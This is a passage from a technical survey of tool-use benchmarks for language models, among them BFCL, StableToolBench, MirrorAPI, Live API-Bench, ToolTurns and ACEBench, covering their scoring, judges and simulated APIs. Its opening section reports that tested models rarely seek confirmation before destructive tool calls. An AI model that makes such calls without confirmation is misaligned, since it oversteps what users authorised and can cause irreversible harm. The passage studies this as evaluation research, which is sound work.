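No other model improved significantly. An answering user helps only a model that asks a useful question and then acts on the reply. The xLAM models hardly ever ask, so the program had almost nothing to answer. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but gained 71 conversations and lost 74. In 15 of the 38 cases where the program said yes to Qwen3-8B, the model then made no call.

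Even Haiku rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 tasks that require a destructive call, it completed six with every such call confirmed, and no other model completed more than one. When these models ask a question, it is nearly always for information. Kovalenko and Redchych also added labels to the function descriptions to show which functions are destructive. The labels, which come from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, had no measurable effect on any of the eight models they tested.

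### Variation between runs

The test of these labels also showed how much the results vary by chance. The labels made no measurable difference, so each open model had in effect taken the same test twice, yet between 22 and 147 of its 800 verdicts changed. Qwen3-8B had the most changes, at 147. They mostly cancelled out, so its average moved by only 0.6 points, but its score on the 200 base tasks fell from 52.0% to 46.5%.

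If each of Qwen3-8B's 147 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the average over 800 tasks would typically shift by about 1.5 points between runs, and sometimes by three. A single run is therefore not enough to show that one model is two points better than another. Kovalenko and Redchych partly avoided this problem by comparing results on the same conversations, but they did not repeat every run.

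CAREFUL-Bench has other limits:

- The simulators leave out some consequences. Placing an order does not reduce the account balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing, so only the human and model annotators could identify such calls as consequential.
- The answering program checks the name of a proposed function but not its arguments. It would approve deleting the wrong file.
- The open models have at most 8 billion parameters, and a budget of $100 ruled out the largest Claude models. One standard run cost $51 with Sonnet 5.5 and would have cost an estimated $193 with Claude Fable 5.1.

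The choice of annotator makes little difference to the result. Llama-xLAM-2-8B loses between 14.0 and 14.5 points on the base tasks under each annotator's set of destructive functions, including the sets that leave out the brake pedal function.

### Web search

Version 4's web search test has 100 questions, each asked in two settings. Each question requires several lookups, and each lookup depends on the one before. For example, one question requires the model to identify the world's most expensive tea, then the country that produces it, then the richest billionaire from that country in April 2025. Each question has a short recorded answer, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

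The model has one tool that searches the web and another that fetches a page. In the first setting, the search results include snippets, the short extracts under each link; in the second they do not, so the model must open pages to see what they contain. According to *AgenticQwen* (2026), the large open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 57.0% with snippets and 36.0% without. Fetched pages can be very long, and *AgenticQwen* attributes most of its own 8-billion-parameter model's shortfall to a limit of 40,000 tokens.

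The searches go through SerpAPI, a paid service, and reach the live web. The questions fix a date so that their answers stay the same, but search results change and pages disappear. Two models tested months apart may therefore not have the same information available. EvalScope warns that a model may score zero if the tester runs out of search credits.

### Memory

The memory test asks whether a model can use information from earlier conversations that it can no longer see. The harness first takes the model through a set of conversations in which it can save notes. It then asks questions, and the model has only its notes to work from. There are 155 questions, and the model answers them with each of three kinds of storage, which *TriAxialKV* (2026) lists:

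- A key-value store holds each note under a name.
- A vector store finds notes by similarity of meaning.
- Recursive summarisation keeps a running summary that the model updates as it goes.

Space is limited, so the model has to decide what to keep, and later searches can't recover facts it didn't save. The prompt that *PORA* (2026) used for this test describes seven main slots of under 300 characters each and an archive of 50 slots. It instructs the model to merge older notes when the archive fills up.

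The table combines results from *AgenticQwen* for Qwen3, *TriAxialKV* for Falcon3, and *Critical-State RL* (2026) for the other two models. The papers' set-ups may differ, so comparing columns is more reliable than comparing rows.

| Model | Key-value store (%) | Vector store (%) | Running summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 14.2 | 15.5 | 47.1 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 10.5 | 16.2 | 48.4 |
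| xLAM | 11.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 36.8 | 28.4 | 49.0 |

All four models scored highest with the running summary, and their scores with it are within two points of each other despite large differences in model size. The other two kinds of storage require the model to find the right note again, and it may fail to do so.

Training can raise these scores considerably. *Critical-State RL* trained xLAM on the moments when it saves or retrieves a note, and the model's key-value score rose from 11.5% to 41.9%. Its average over the three kinds of storage rose from 34.5% to 50.5%, far more than the variation of about two points between repeated runs. Gemma's average rose from 38.1% to 52.7%, but the second figure comes from the best of five training mixtures, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

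### The overall score

The overall score for version 4 is a weighted average of five parts:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × curated + 0.1 × abstention

The live and curated parts are the single-turn tests, which BFCL scores by syntax-tree matching. In EvalScope's sample output, the agentic part is the average of the web search and memory scores, and each of these is an average over its own settings. The sample is a trial run of the model qwen-plus on ten tasks per category, so the scores themselves mean little, but they show the calculation:

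| Part | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (search 0.55, memory 0.167) | 0.358 | 0.4 | 0.143 |
| Multi-turn | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.113 |
| Live | 0.850 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Curated | 0.850 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Abstention | 0.950 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Overall | | | 0.521 |

The weights make some tasks count far more than others. Web search makes up 20% of the overall score and has 200 tasks, so each task counts for 0.1 points. The 1,351 live tasks make up 10%, or about 0.007 points each. A ten-point gain in web search raises the overall score by two points, twice as much as the same gain on the live tasks.

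Berkeley's package counts any category the tester has not run as zero in the overall score. If the tester skipped web search and memory, a model with perfect results everywhere else would get 60%. For this reason, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), an earlier study by Kovalenko and Redchych, reports no overall score. A low overall score in a paper may only mean that the researchers did not pay for web searches.

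### Standings

Berkeley publishes the official standings on a live leaderboard. Kovalenko and Redchych's multi-turn scores, dated 4 November 2026, are more recent than most published results, but the researchers ran the tests themselves and covered only 13 models. Liu and Han also ran their own tests, and they state that their rankings hold only among the models they ran. Both studies used the package's 23 March 2026 release, which was still the latest in September.

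Different testers can get different scores for the same model on the same release. Phi-4-mini scored zero in all four multi-turn versions because the decoder BFCL assigns to it found no calls in its output. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Wang (2026) in which one model's score on version 4 rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when only the software layer serving it changed.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares hosted versions of open models with copies the testers run themselves, using 500 BFCL tasks and two other tests. In November 2026, 24 of the 103 hosted versions scored significantly below the testers' own copy. In the index's previous version, the BFCL part had an average margin of error of 2.9 points, even with three runs of every task.

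## StableToolBench and the problem of unstable APIs

Only the web search test in BFCL depends on outside services, but every task in ToolBench did. When many of ToolBench's services stopped working, the same models got different scores. StableToolBench keeps the responses constant by storing real ones and generating the rest with a language model, so a model can succeed at a task using generated information that is false.

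### ToolBench's tasks and pass rate

On RapidAPI, a tool usually contains several APIs. A basketball tool, for example, has one API for all league news and another for news from a chosen source. ToolBench's 16,464 APIs belong to 3,451 tools in 49 categories.

Qin and colleagues created each task by sampling a few APIs and asking ChatGPT for a request that would need them. Their prompt includes an example in which someone wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it, and so needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. These requests cover many combinations of tools, but few people seem likely to make them.

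The test set has 1,100 tasks. The model receives descriptions of the relevant APIs and two special functions, one for finishing with an answer and one for giving up. Qin and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, which they call ReACT and later papers call chain of thought, the model reasons in writing, makes a call, reads the result and continues along a single path. In the second, tree search, the model can go back to an earlier step and try something else when it reaches a dead end.

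Tree search raised ChatGPT's pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8% and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%. Because tree search makes more attempts, the researchers repeated ReACT in a separate comparison until it cost as much as tree search. ChatGPT passed 44.5% of tasks with repeated ReACT and 63.8% with tree search.

ChatGPT also judged whether the task was solvable with the available tools and whether the answer solved it. It judged each run at least four times, and the majority verdict counted. A run could pass without giving the user anything if the model tried all the APIs, got nothing useful and gave up, or if it refused an unsolvable task. These rules keep a model from losing points because a service is down, but they also make the pass rate depend on how often ChatGPT labels a task unsolvable.

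### Failed calls and changed scores

For their 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of ToolBench's APIs and sorted the APIs' responses by keywords in the error messages.

| Result of the call | APIs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4 |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8 |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7 |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4 |
| Changed parameters | 591 | 3.6 |
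| Not found | 583 | 3.5 |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5 |

Services that had shut down account for only some of the failures behind the 44.4% success rate. The parsing errors came from faults in ToolBench's local copy of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues fixed. Without these errors, about 60% of calls succeeded. Before the fix, a parsing error hindered a model taking the test as much as a dead service did. The "no connection" group also includes time-outs and rate limits, which may be temporary.

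Guo and colleagues also tried to reproduce ToolBench's published scores on one group of 200 single-tool tasks. ChatGPT with tree search scored 53.2%, close to the published 54.5%. ToolLLaMA, the open model that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench, fell from 57.0% to 34.0% with tree search and from 25.0% to 15.0% with chain of thought. Some of this drop may have come from a fault in the project's code for running ToolLLaMA rather than from the services. According to Guo and colleagues' release notes, the project found the fault in September 2024, and correcting it raised the model's StableToolBench scores by 8 points with tree search and 14 with chain of thought.

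*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar problems. ToolBench's server was temporarily offline, so the researchers called the services through their own RapidAPI accounts. They found that pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT was the judge, and they suspected that changes in the services had made some tasks unsolvable.

The judge caused problems even when the model and the tasks stayed the same. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo three times with each method on the 200 single-tool tasks:

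| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged to solve the task | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought, 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5 |
| Chain of thought, 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Tree search, 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5 |
| Tree search, 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5 |
| Tree search, 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0 |

In the first run of each method, chain of thought solved 19 tasks and tree search solved 17, yet tree search's pass rate was 17.5 points (35 tasks) higher because tasks judged unsolvable passed automatically. The judge called 68 tasks unsolvable in the tree-search run and 23 in the chain-of-thought run, a difference of 45 automatic passes. The tasks were identical, so the two counts should have been the same. Over all three runs, the average pass rate was 34.0% with chain of thought and 50.7% with tree search, but the two methods solved 9.2% and 9.8% of tasks,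 respectively.

The published counts do not fully explain the pass rates. When the judge was unsure, a run could pass at random. But even if every unsure verdict in the first chain-of-thought run had become a pass, only 62 runs could have passed (23 unsolvable tasks, 19 solved ones and 20 unsure verdicts), whereas a pass rate of 33.0% means 66 did. Either the counts or the description of the rules must be slightly wrong, though the automatic passes have a much larger effect than this discrepancy.

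### The virtual API server

StableToolBench puts a server between the model and the services. The server first looks for a stored response to the same API with the same arguments. If there is none, it tries the real service, and it uses a simulator only if the service fails. The simulator is GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples from the store. The server stores any new response, so the next model to make an identical call gets an identical result. By 12 February 2024, the store held 164,980 responses, 83% of them from Guo and colleagues' experiments.

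The store helps only if a new model makes calls that earlier models have made. It contained about 97% of the responses needed for the four combinations of model and method that Guo and colleagues had used to fill it, and between 76% and 91% of those needed for newer models. A version of the store with 92% as many responses covered only about 35% of the same models' calls, so most of the matches depended on the last 8% of responses added. Coverage may be lower for models released since then, which may write their arguments differently and rely much more on the simulator.

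To test stability, Guo and colleagues disabled some of the tools that still worked. Without the virtual server, the disabled tools returned a message saying that nothing useful had been found, and scores dropped considerably. With the server, scores barely changed. GPT-4 with tree search scored 69.7% with every working tool available and 69.9% with half of them disabled, and none of the eight combinations tested changed by more than two points. The design almost guarantees this result, because the simulator takes over whenever a tool is disabled. The test shows that the scores are stable, but it doesn't measure the quality of the simulated responses.

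Three other experiments addressed their quality:

- Three annotators compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and judged which looked more like the output of a real service. They could not reliably tell them apart, and chose the simulated response more often than the real one.
- One person checked 50 simulated responses against the documentation and found 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain.
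- The researchers made five different calls to each of 60 simulated APIs. Only two APIs gave the same response twice, so the simulator does take the arguments into account.

These experiments measure plausibility, which is what Guo and colleagues wanted. They argue that a simulated weather service doesn't need to return the real temperature as long as it returns a reasonable one.

The simulator is also instructed to leave the error field empty and provide about 100 to 200 words of useful content, even when most of the real examples are error messages. If a model asks for the forecast in a city that does not exist, the simulator may return one, whereas a real service would probably return an error.

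### Solvable tasks and their scores

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 classify all 1,100 tasks once as solvable or unsolvable, so that the judge no longer decided this in each run. They kept the 765 tasks that a majority of the models classified as solvable. The models rejected tasks with invalid details, such as a false email address, and tasks that needed more information from the user. StableToolBench therefore cannot test whether a model asks for missing information.

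The classification is uncertain. On 100 tasks that people had labelled, Gemini Pro classified about 82% correctly, GPT-4 Turbo about 80% and Claude 2 about 71%. A majority vote may be more accurate than any single model, but some of the 765 tasks are probably still unsolvable.

The main score is the solvable pass rate. A judge labels each answer solved, unsolved or unsure. In the paper, Guo and colleagues list the outcomes as "Solved, Unsolved, or Unsure" and their values as 1, 0.5 and 0. Taken literally, a failed answer would earn half a point and a doubtful one nothing. The last two values are almost certainly swapped, and the intended formula is:

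solvable pass rate = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / all tasks

The project's results support this reading. ToolLLaMA later scored 22.8% on average. If failed answers earned half a point, a score that low would require the judge to have marked at least 54% of the answers as unsure. In the six runs shown above, an earlier judge marked 5% to 11% as unsure.

The second score, the solvable win rate, compares a model with GPT-3.5 Turbo using chain of thought. If only one of them solves a task, that one wins. Otherwise, the judge decides which attempt was better.

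GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge for both scores. Three people labelled a sample of 50 answers and 50 comparisons to check the new judge. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them on 74% of the answers and 78% of the comparisons, while GPT-3.5 agreed on 68% and 56%. The improvement on comparisons is large, but on answers GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labels in only three more cases out of 50, which could easily be chance.

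In June 2024 the project switched to a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo because the earlier one could give unstable verdicts. It rescored answers that the models had produced in February, so nothing differed except the judge. With tree search, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | Earlier judge (%) | Later judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 69.9 | 62.2 |
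| GPT-4 (0613) | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 68.1 | 63.0 |

The model that had ranked last moved to first place. The project publishes these scores with a margin of about one point, but that margin covers only the variation when the same judge scores the same answers repeatedly. A solvable pass rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the exact version of the judge.

### MirrorAPI

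Guo and colleagues saw their dependence on GPT-4 as a weakness because OpenAI could change the model and alter the simulated responses. They expected to replace GPT-4 with an open model trained to simulate API responses. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* introduced such a model in 2025. It is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that takes an API's documentation and a request, and simulates the real service's response.

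The researchers first collected RapidAPI's documentation again and checked which services still worked. A language model generated situations in which someone might use each API and wrote 200 requests per API to fit them. The researchers sent these requests to the real services and recorded the responses. They discarded most of the failures but kept about 10,000 caused by missing or incorrect arguments, so that the simulator would learn to reject bad requests. GPT-4o added synthetic examples for APIs with few real ones. This produced 95,872 pairs of requests and responses from about 7,500 APIs. For 44,440 of them, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation of how the service might have arrived at its response.

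The table compares simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Test requests | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIs in the training data, successful calls | 10.0–14.8 | 12.1–15.9 | 74.2–86.3 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |

Training helped MirrorAPI most with APIs in its training data. On successful calls to new APIs, its score was less than half as high. GPT-4o also rated how well the responses to these calls followed the documentation and the request, giving o1-preview 7.67 out of 10 and MirrorAPI 6.86. MirrorAPI reproduced failures very well, perhaps because error messages are worded similarly across services.

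BLEU measures shared word sequences, so a simulated forecast in the right format but with the wrong temperatures can score higher than a correct forecast worded differently from the real one.

The researchers also ran a more practical test, comparing models' scores with simulated services to their scores with real ones. They could not use StableToolBench's tasks because many of the services no longer existed, so they generated new tasks from working APIs and removed any in which a tool failed, which left 158. They then ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA on these tasks with the real services, with GPT-4o as the simulator, and with MirrorAPI as the simulator. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with real services, while scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were significantly lower. A general model's simulated responses can therefore look convincing to annotators, as they did in 2024,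 and still change the scores of the models being tested.

The general MirrorAPI model did not transfer well to StableToolBench's own tools, with a BLEU score of 27.1 on 200 stored calls. The researchers therefore trained a second version, MirrorAPI-Cache, on about 110,000 stored responses, and it scored 84.9 on the same calls.

With MirrorAPI-Cache answering the calls and GPT-4o judging, the solvable pass rates are much lower than those from 2024:

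| Model | Chain of thought (%) | Tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 22.8 | 22.9 |

The simulator and the judge both changed, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, and the comparison between the two methods is more informative. Tree search no longer has a clear advantage. The researchers think this is because fewer calls fail, so there is less reason to go back and try again. Much of tree search's success in ToolBench may have come from coping with broken services and from a judge that passed tasks it labelled unsolvable.

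*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* also introduces a score for whether the final answer is complete. A small model trained to assign this score agreed with human annotators on 88.3% of 77 examples. GPT-4o with tree search scored 45.3%. The judge reads only the request and the final answer, so it cannot detect an answer that the tested model made up without using the tools.

### What an invented response can test

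Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on Friday, and the simulator returns three invented flights. The test can still show whether the model chose the flight-search tool, entered the right cities and date, picked the lowest of the three prices and reported it accurately. These useful skills don't depend on whether the flights exist, and a developer comparing two models on them benefits when both receive the same responses.

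StableToolBench cannot show whether a model's answer is true. This matters more when the model has several sources of information. A strong model may notice that a simulated price is absurd or a simulated population figure is wrong, but it gets no credit for pointing this out if the judge treats the tool's response as evidence. Stored responses have a similar problem, because a real response from February 2024 to a request for today's football matches is out of date even if the server reproduces it exactly.

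Invented responses may also contradict each other. The prompt for the 2024 simulator contains the API's documentation, some examples and the current request, but not the earlier calls in the same task. If a flight search returns a flight number and the model then looks up that flight, the simulator has to invent the details again and may give a different price or departure time. For the same reason, a simulated booking leaves no record for a later call to find. BFCL's multi-turn tests don't have this problem because they use programs with a database.

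The other gap is that StableToolBench removed most service failures along with the instability. MirrorAPI can reject a request with a missing argument, but the researchers did not simulate connection problems, although they note that a tester could add them. In real use, a model has to decide whether to retry a service that times out, switch to another or tell the user about the failure. ToolBench tested this unintentionally, and the failures varied from month to month.

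### Live API-Bench

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in March 2026) takes a different approach by building working APIs on top of real databases. The APIs are "live" in that the model can call them during the test. They run on the tester's own computer, so no outside company can switch them off.

Elder and colleagues started with BIRD, a collection of databases with questions written by people. Each question comes with a query that finds the answer, written in SQL, the standard language for databases. They converted the queries for 11 databases into sequences of API calls, and kept only the sequences that returned the same result as the original query. Scoring needs no LLM judge because the correct answer is known in advance.

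They made three versions:

| Version | Questions | Tools offered per question | Calls needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 665 | 7 | 2.7 |
| SEL | 651 | 49 | 2.9 |
| REST | 1,257 | 125 | 1 |

For one question about schools, the SLOT version requires the model to filter the data for magnet schools, apply a second filter with a minimum value and then retrieve a column. The tools are general, so the hard part is choosing the right arguments and order. SEL replaces many of the arguments with separate tools, so that, for instance, `filter_data` with the condition `equal_to` becomes `select_data_equal_to`. In REST, a single specialised API answers the whole question, and the model has to find it among many others.

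The models were mostly from 2024, and they did badly. When they had to write all their calls at once, the best completion rates were 7% on SLOT, 16% on SEL and 47% on REST. Four of the models also worked step by step for up to ten rounds, reading each result before making the next call, and their best rates were 15%, 17% and 50%. Many of the SLOT failures came from output in the wrong format, so poor planning only partly explains the low scores.

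With 90% of the REST tools removed, GPT-4o completed 71% of the tasks, so the number of tools accounts for only part of the difficulty. Replacing the names of functions and arguments with meaningless ones lowered scores on REST by only about 3%, but scores on SLOT and SEL fell to nearly zero. The REST descriptions contain enough detail for a model to manage without the names.

Live API-Bench avoids most of the problems of invented responses. The data are real, two calls cannot contradict each other, and a wrong answer cannot pass by convincing a judge. But it covers a narrower range of tasks. Its tools only read data, so a model never books, sends or deletes anything. Elder and colleagues also left out questions that need more complex queries, such as nested ones, to keep the reference solutions unambiguous. A REST tool made to answer one question is also unlike most services a developer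 would connect to a model.

### ToolTurns

In StableToolBench, the user sends only one message, which contains everything the model needs. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) keeps the RapidAPI tools but uses multi-turn conversations. Its 2,620 problems use 1,827 tools. Each problem begins with a vague request and continues with two follow-up requests, which a simulated user writes in response to the conversation so far.

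In one problem, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is. The user has four details in mind (NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October), but the model learns them only if it asks. It must then choose among 48 APIs from a basketball service, a web search service and a geographic database. If StableToolBench has a stored response to an API call, the model receives that response. Otherwise, Qwen3-32B, which also plays the user, generates one. GPT-OSS-120B judges each request separately.

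| Model | All requests (%) | Full conversations (%) | First request (%) | Second follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5 | 36.4 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5 | 33.9 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0 | 29.0 | 65.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.9 | 29.3 | 67.6 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 25.1 | 65.2 | 50.3 |
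| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 49.0 |

A conversation counts as complete only if all three requests succeed. If Opus 4.8's successes were independent, it would complete 0.696³, or about 34%, of conversations. It completed 39.8%, so successes tend to occur in the same conversations. This may be because some problems are easier than others, or because a model that finds the right tool early keeps benefiting from it.

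Every model scored lower on the follow-ups than on the first request. Part of this decline may come from the scoring rather than from models losing track as a conversation goes on. The judge receives only the tool results from the current request, so if a model correctly reuses a date that it looked up two requests earlier, the judge may treat the date as having no source. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this but have not measured how much of the decline it explains. GPT-OSS-120B also declined because, in 56.1% of its conversations, it wrote an answer as ordinary text without calling the function that closes a request, so the request stayed open.

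The researchers also had the judge rate each conversation on qualities such as consistency and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall rating, although it was second to last in completing requests. It made the fewest calls of any model, averaging 3.6 per conversation, and the ratings reward efficiency even when the user doesn't get an answer.

ToolTurns reuses the simulated responses along with the tools. Over three requests, these responses are more likely to contradict each other or to be plainly wrong, and a good assistant should correct an error when it notices one. Gholami and colleagues warn that their judge can penalise a model for making such a correction, because the judge checks the answer against what the tool returned.

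## ACEBench's three kinds of test

StableToolBench and ToolTurns need a language model to judge whether an answer is good enough. ACEBench also uses invented tools, but a program does all the scoring, so each task needs a recorded answer or final state.

### Gaps in earlier benchmarks

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, had several complaints about earlier benchmarks. BFCL's multi-turn conversations use fixed content. Few benchmarks break results down by type of argument or test whether a model can use information about a particular user. Most ignore faulty requests or score responses to them too simply. The LLM judges used in ToolBench and StableToolBench are expensive. τ-bench has a user who reacts, but they considered its two domains too narrow.

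The complaint about faulty requests was fair, because BFCL has tests with missing information but its checker skips the turn in which the information is missing. The complaint about fixed conversations also applies to ACEBench, because most of its multi-turn items are recorded conversations.

### Building the data

Language models wrote the Normal and Special items. A model first read real technical manuals, API documentation and product specifications, and extracted subject areas and possible tool functions for each. It arranged these in a tree and kept adding branches, and the tree then guided the writing of tool descriptions. The resulting 4,538 APIs, in English and Chinese, cover 68 subject areas within eight broad domains such as finance, health and entertainment.

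A single model wrote the dialogue for simple items, using a template. For more complex items, three models played the user, the assistant and the tool. Chen and colleagues say each item offers three to six tools, usually chosen at random, though the eclipse example below has only two.

The first version of the paper has the fuller account of how Chen and colleagues checked the items:

1. A program looked for formatting errors, unclear tool descriptions and calls that could not run.
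2. Language models answered specific questions about each item, such as whether the chosen tool could solve the user's problem, and voted on its quality.
3. Three leading models took the test. Their results helped to flag about 20% of the items as possibly faulty in the first round.
4. Two experts reviewed each flagged item independently, and a third combined their suggestions and made the corrections.

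ACEBench repeated the testing and correction three times. This procedure is good at finding items where strong models disagree with the recorded answer. It is worse at finding mistakes that those models share with the model that wrote the item, because such items may never reach an expert.

Experts built the Agent tasks by hand, including the code for the simulated services, the rules and the users' requests.

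The English and Chinese versions are meant to be parallel, but EvalScope counts 1,023 items in English and 1,017 in Chinese. The table shows the English items. The figures in the last column follow from the scoring formula and the published results, but are not official.

| Part | What it contains | English items | Share of overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: single-turn | one call, or several parallel calls | 200 | 9.6 |
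| Normal: multi-turn | turns from recorded conversations | 223 | 9.6 |
| Normal: similar APIs | tools that are easy to confuse | 50 | 4.8 |
| Normal: preference | a user profile to draw on | 50 | 4.8 |
| Normal: atom | tools with one type of argument | 300 | 28.9 |
| Special: incomplete | required information missing | 50 | 8.9 |
| Special: error | a value in the wrong form | 50 | 8.9 |
| Special: irrelevant | no suitable tool | 50 | 8.9 |
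| Agent: multi-step | the user speaks once | 20 | 7.7 |
| Agent: multi-turn | a simulated user | 30 | 7.7 |

The "atom" items make up half of the Normal score. Each uses tools whose arguments are all of one type, such as numbers, lists or options from a fixed set, so researchers can see which types cause errors.

### Normal

In one single-turn item, which EvalScope reproduces, a user planning a trip asks when the next total solar eclipse will be visible in Athens over the next five years. The prompt gives the date as 1 January 2023. The model can choose between a tool for analysing eclipses and one for adjusting microphones, and it has to write its call in the form `[ToolName(argument='value')]`. The recorded answer is a single call to the eclipse tool, with arguments specifying total eclipses between 1 January 2023 and 1 January 2028 and the coordinates of Athens (latitude 37.9838, longitude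 23.7275).

The model earns one point if syntax-tree matching finds the right function and an accepted value for every argument, and zero otherwise. Some items have several accepted answers, but this one accepts only one value for each argument. A model that ended the five years on 31 December 2027, or gave the latitude as 37.98, would have failed an exact comparison even though its call was equally useful.

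The output must contain only the bracketed call. In two answers in Hugging Face's *ACEBench trajectories*, a collection of scored runs by 30 models, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a sentence of explanation before its call and scored zero both times.

The correct choice of tool in the similar-API items can be debatable. In one, a parent reports that a vein on a baby's nose has been visible for five days, and that the baby is crying a lot and eating less. One tool checks common causes and suggests actions. The other checks for persistent visibility and related symptoms, and recommends seeing a doctor. The symptoms point towards the second tool, but many people would need to reread the descriptions to choose between them.

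In the preference items, the model also receives a profile of the user. One profile gives Michael Smith's email address, his home in Los Angeles and his recent takeaway orders. When he asks for a change to his account, the model has to find the values it needs in the profile instead of asking him.

### Special

A user who is thinking of moving a business to the Middle East asks for a list of major cities. The only tool, `Get_Middle_East_Cities`, requires a sort order, either ascending or descending, and the user has not given one. The correct response is:

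```
["Missing necessary parameters (sort) for the api (Get_Middle_East_Cities)"]
```

A model fails if it guesses the order and calls the tool. In a variant where the user wants the cities sorted by internet speed, one model also failed because it named "sort by" as the missing parameter.

The other two kinds of Special item each require a different sentence from the model. If a user asks about a tennis team called "Team@1234" and the tool accepts only letters and spaces, the model must name the invalid value and the parameter. If the user wants a restaurant in New York and the tools cover only weather and travel destinations, the model must write that it cannot solve the problem because of "the limitations of the function".

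This test is more demanding than BFCL's irrelevance test, which a model passes by writing anything other than a call. Here the model has to identify the fault, so a developer can see which kinds it misses. But the prompt lists the three possible faults and gives the sentence to write for each, so the test shows whether a model can diagnose a problem when warned that there may be one, and a customer's request doesn't include that warning.

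The required wording also makes failures hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues divide them into "error detection", where the model misses the problem or does not report it in the required format, and "error correction", where it notices a problem but describes it unclearly. Llama-3.1-8B had 151 failures on incomplete and malformed requests, of which 145 were "error detection". That category could include both guessing the sort order and asking the user for it without the required wording.

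Some of the examples that Chen and colleagues give of how they made these items contain mistakes:

- In the prompt for writing incomplete requests, an example user wants a triangle's area and gives both measurements, 5 for the base and 10 for the height. The example then labels the base and the height as missing.
- A user asks for a flight to Beijing. The tool requires a departure city, a destination and a date, and the user gives only the destination, but the reference answer lists only the departure city as missing.
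- A malformed request names the team "footbaoo$156", while its answer quotes "football$156".

The last of these may be a misprint in the paper. The flight example matters more, because a careful model would report two missing values and the reference lists only one.

### Agent

The Agent tasks take place in a sandbox, a set of simulated services whose state the model's calls can change. Chen and colleagues describe four scenarios: a mobile phone, a food-delivery platform, a bank and a travel-booking service. Each scenario has rules. On the phone, for example, the model must log in before it reads messages and must ask which message to delete if the memory is full.

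Suppose a user wants the contents of a friend's message saved as a reminder. The ideal process has three calls: log in to the phone, view the message and add the reminder. Two scores apply:

end-to-end accuracy = 1 if every attribute of the final state matches the target, otherwise 0

process accuracy = *n* / *m*

Here *m* is the number of calls in the ideal process and *n* is the number of those calls that the model's process matches. A model that logs in and views the message but never adds the reminder gets 2/3 for process accuracy and 0 for end-to-end accuracy. End-to-end accuracy is 1 only if the phone's final state, including the reminder, matches the target exactly.

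Process accuracy helps separate a model that nearly finished from one that never started. It is less useful for judging whether a model followed the rules. For example, after viewing a message, the model is supposed to ask whether the user wants to reply. If the user does not, the question involves no call and changes nothing on the phone, so skipping it would not lower either score.

### Recorded and live conversations

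Both Normal and Agent have a category called "multi-turn", but the model does quite different things in them.

In one Normal conversation, a farmer asks about the risk of pests in a rice crop. The assistant asks for the temperature and humidity, gets them and makes a tool call. The farmer then asks about maintenance for a machine, and the assistant asks for its sensor readings, which the farmer provides. The model being tested reads a recording of all this and writes only the next call. It must take the device's identifier from one message and the temperature, vibration and humidity from another, and ignore the temperature and humidity given earlier for the crop. This tests whether the model can find the right details in a conversation, but not whether it would ask for them, because the recorded assistant has already done so.

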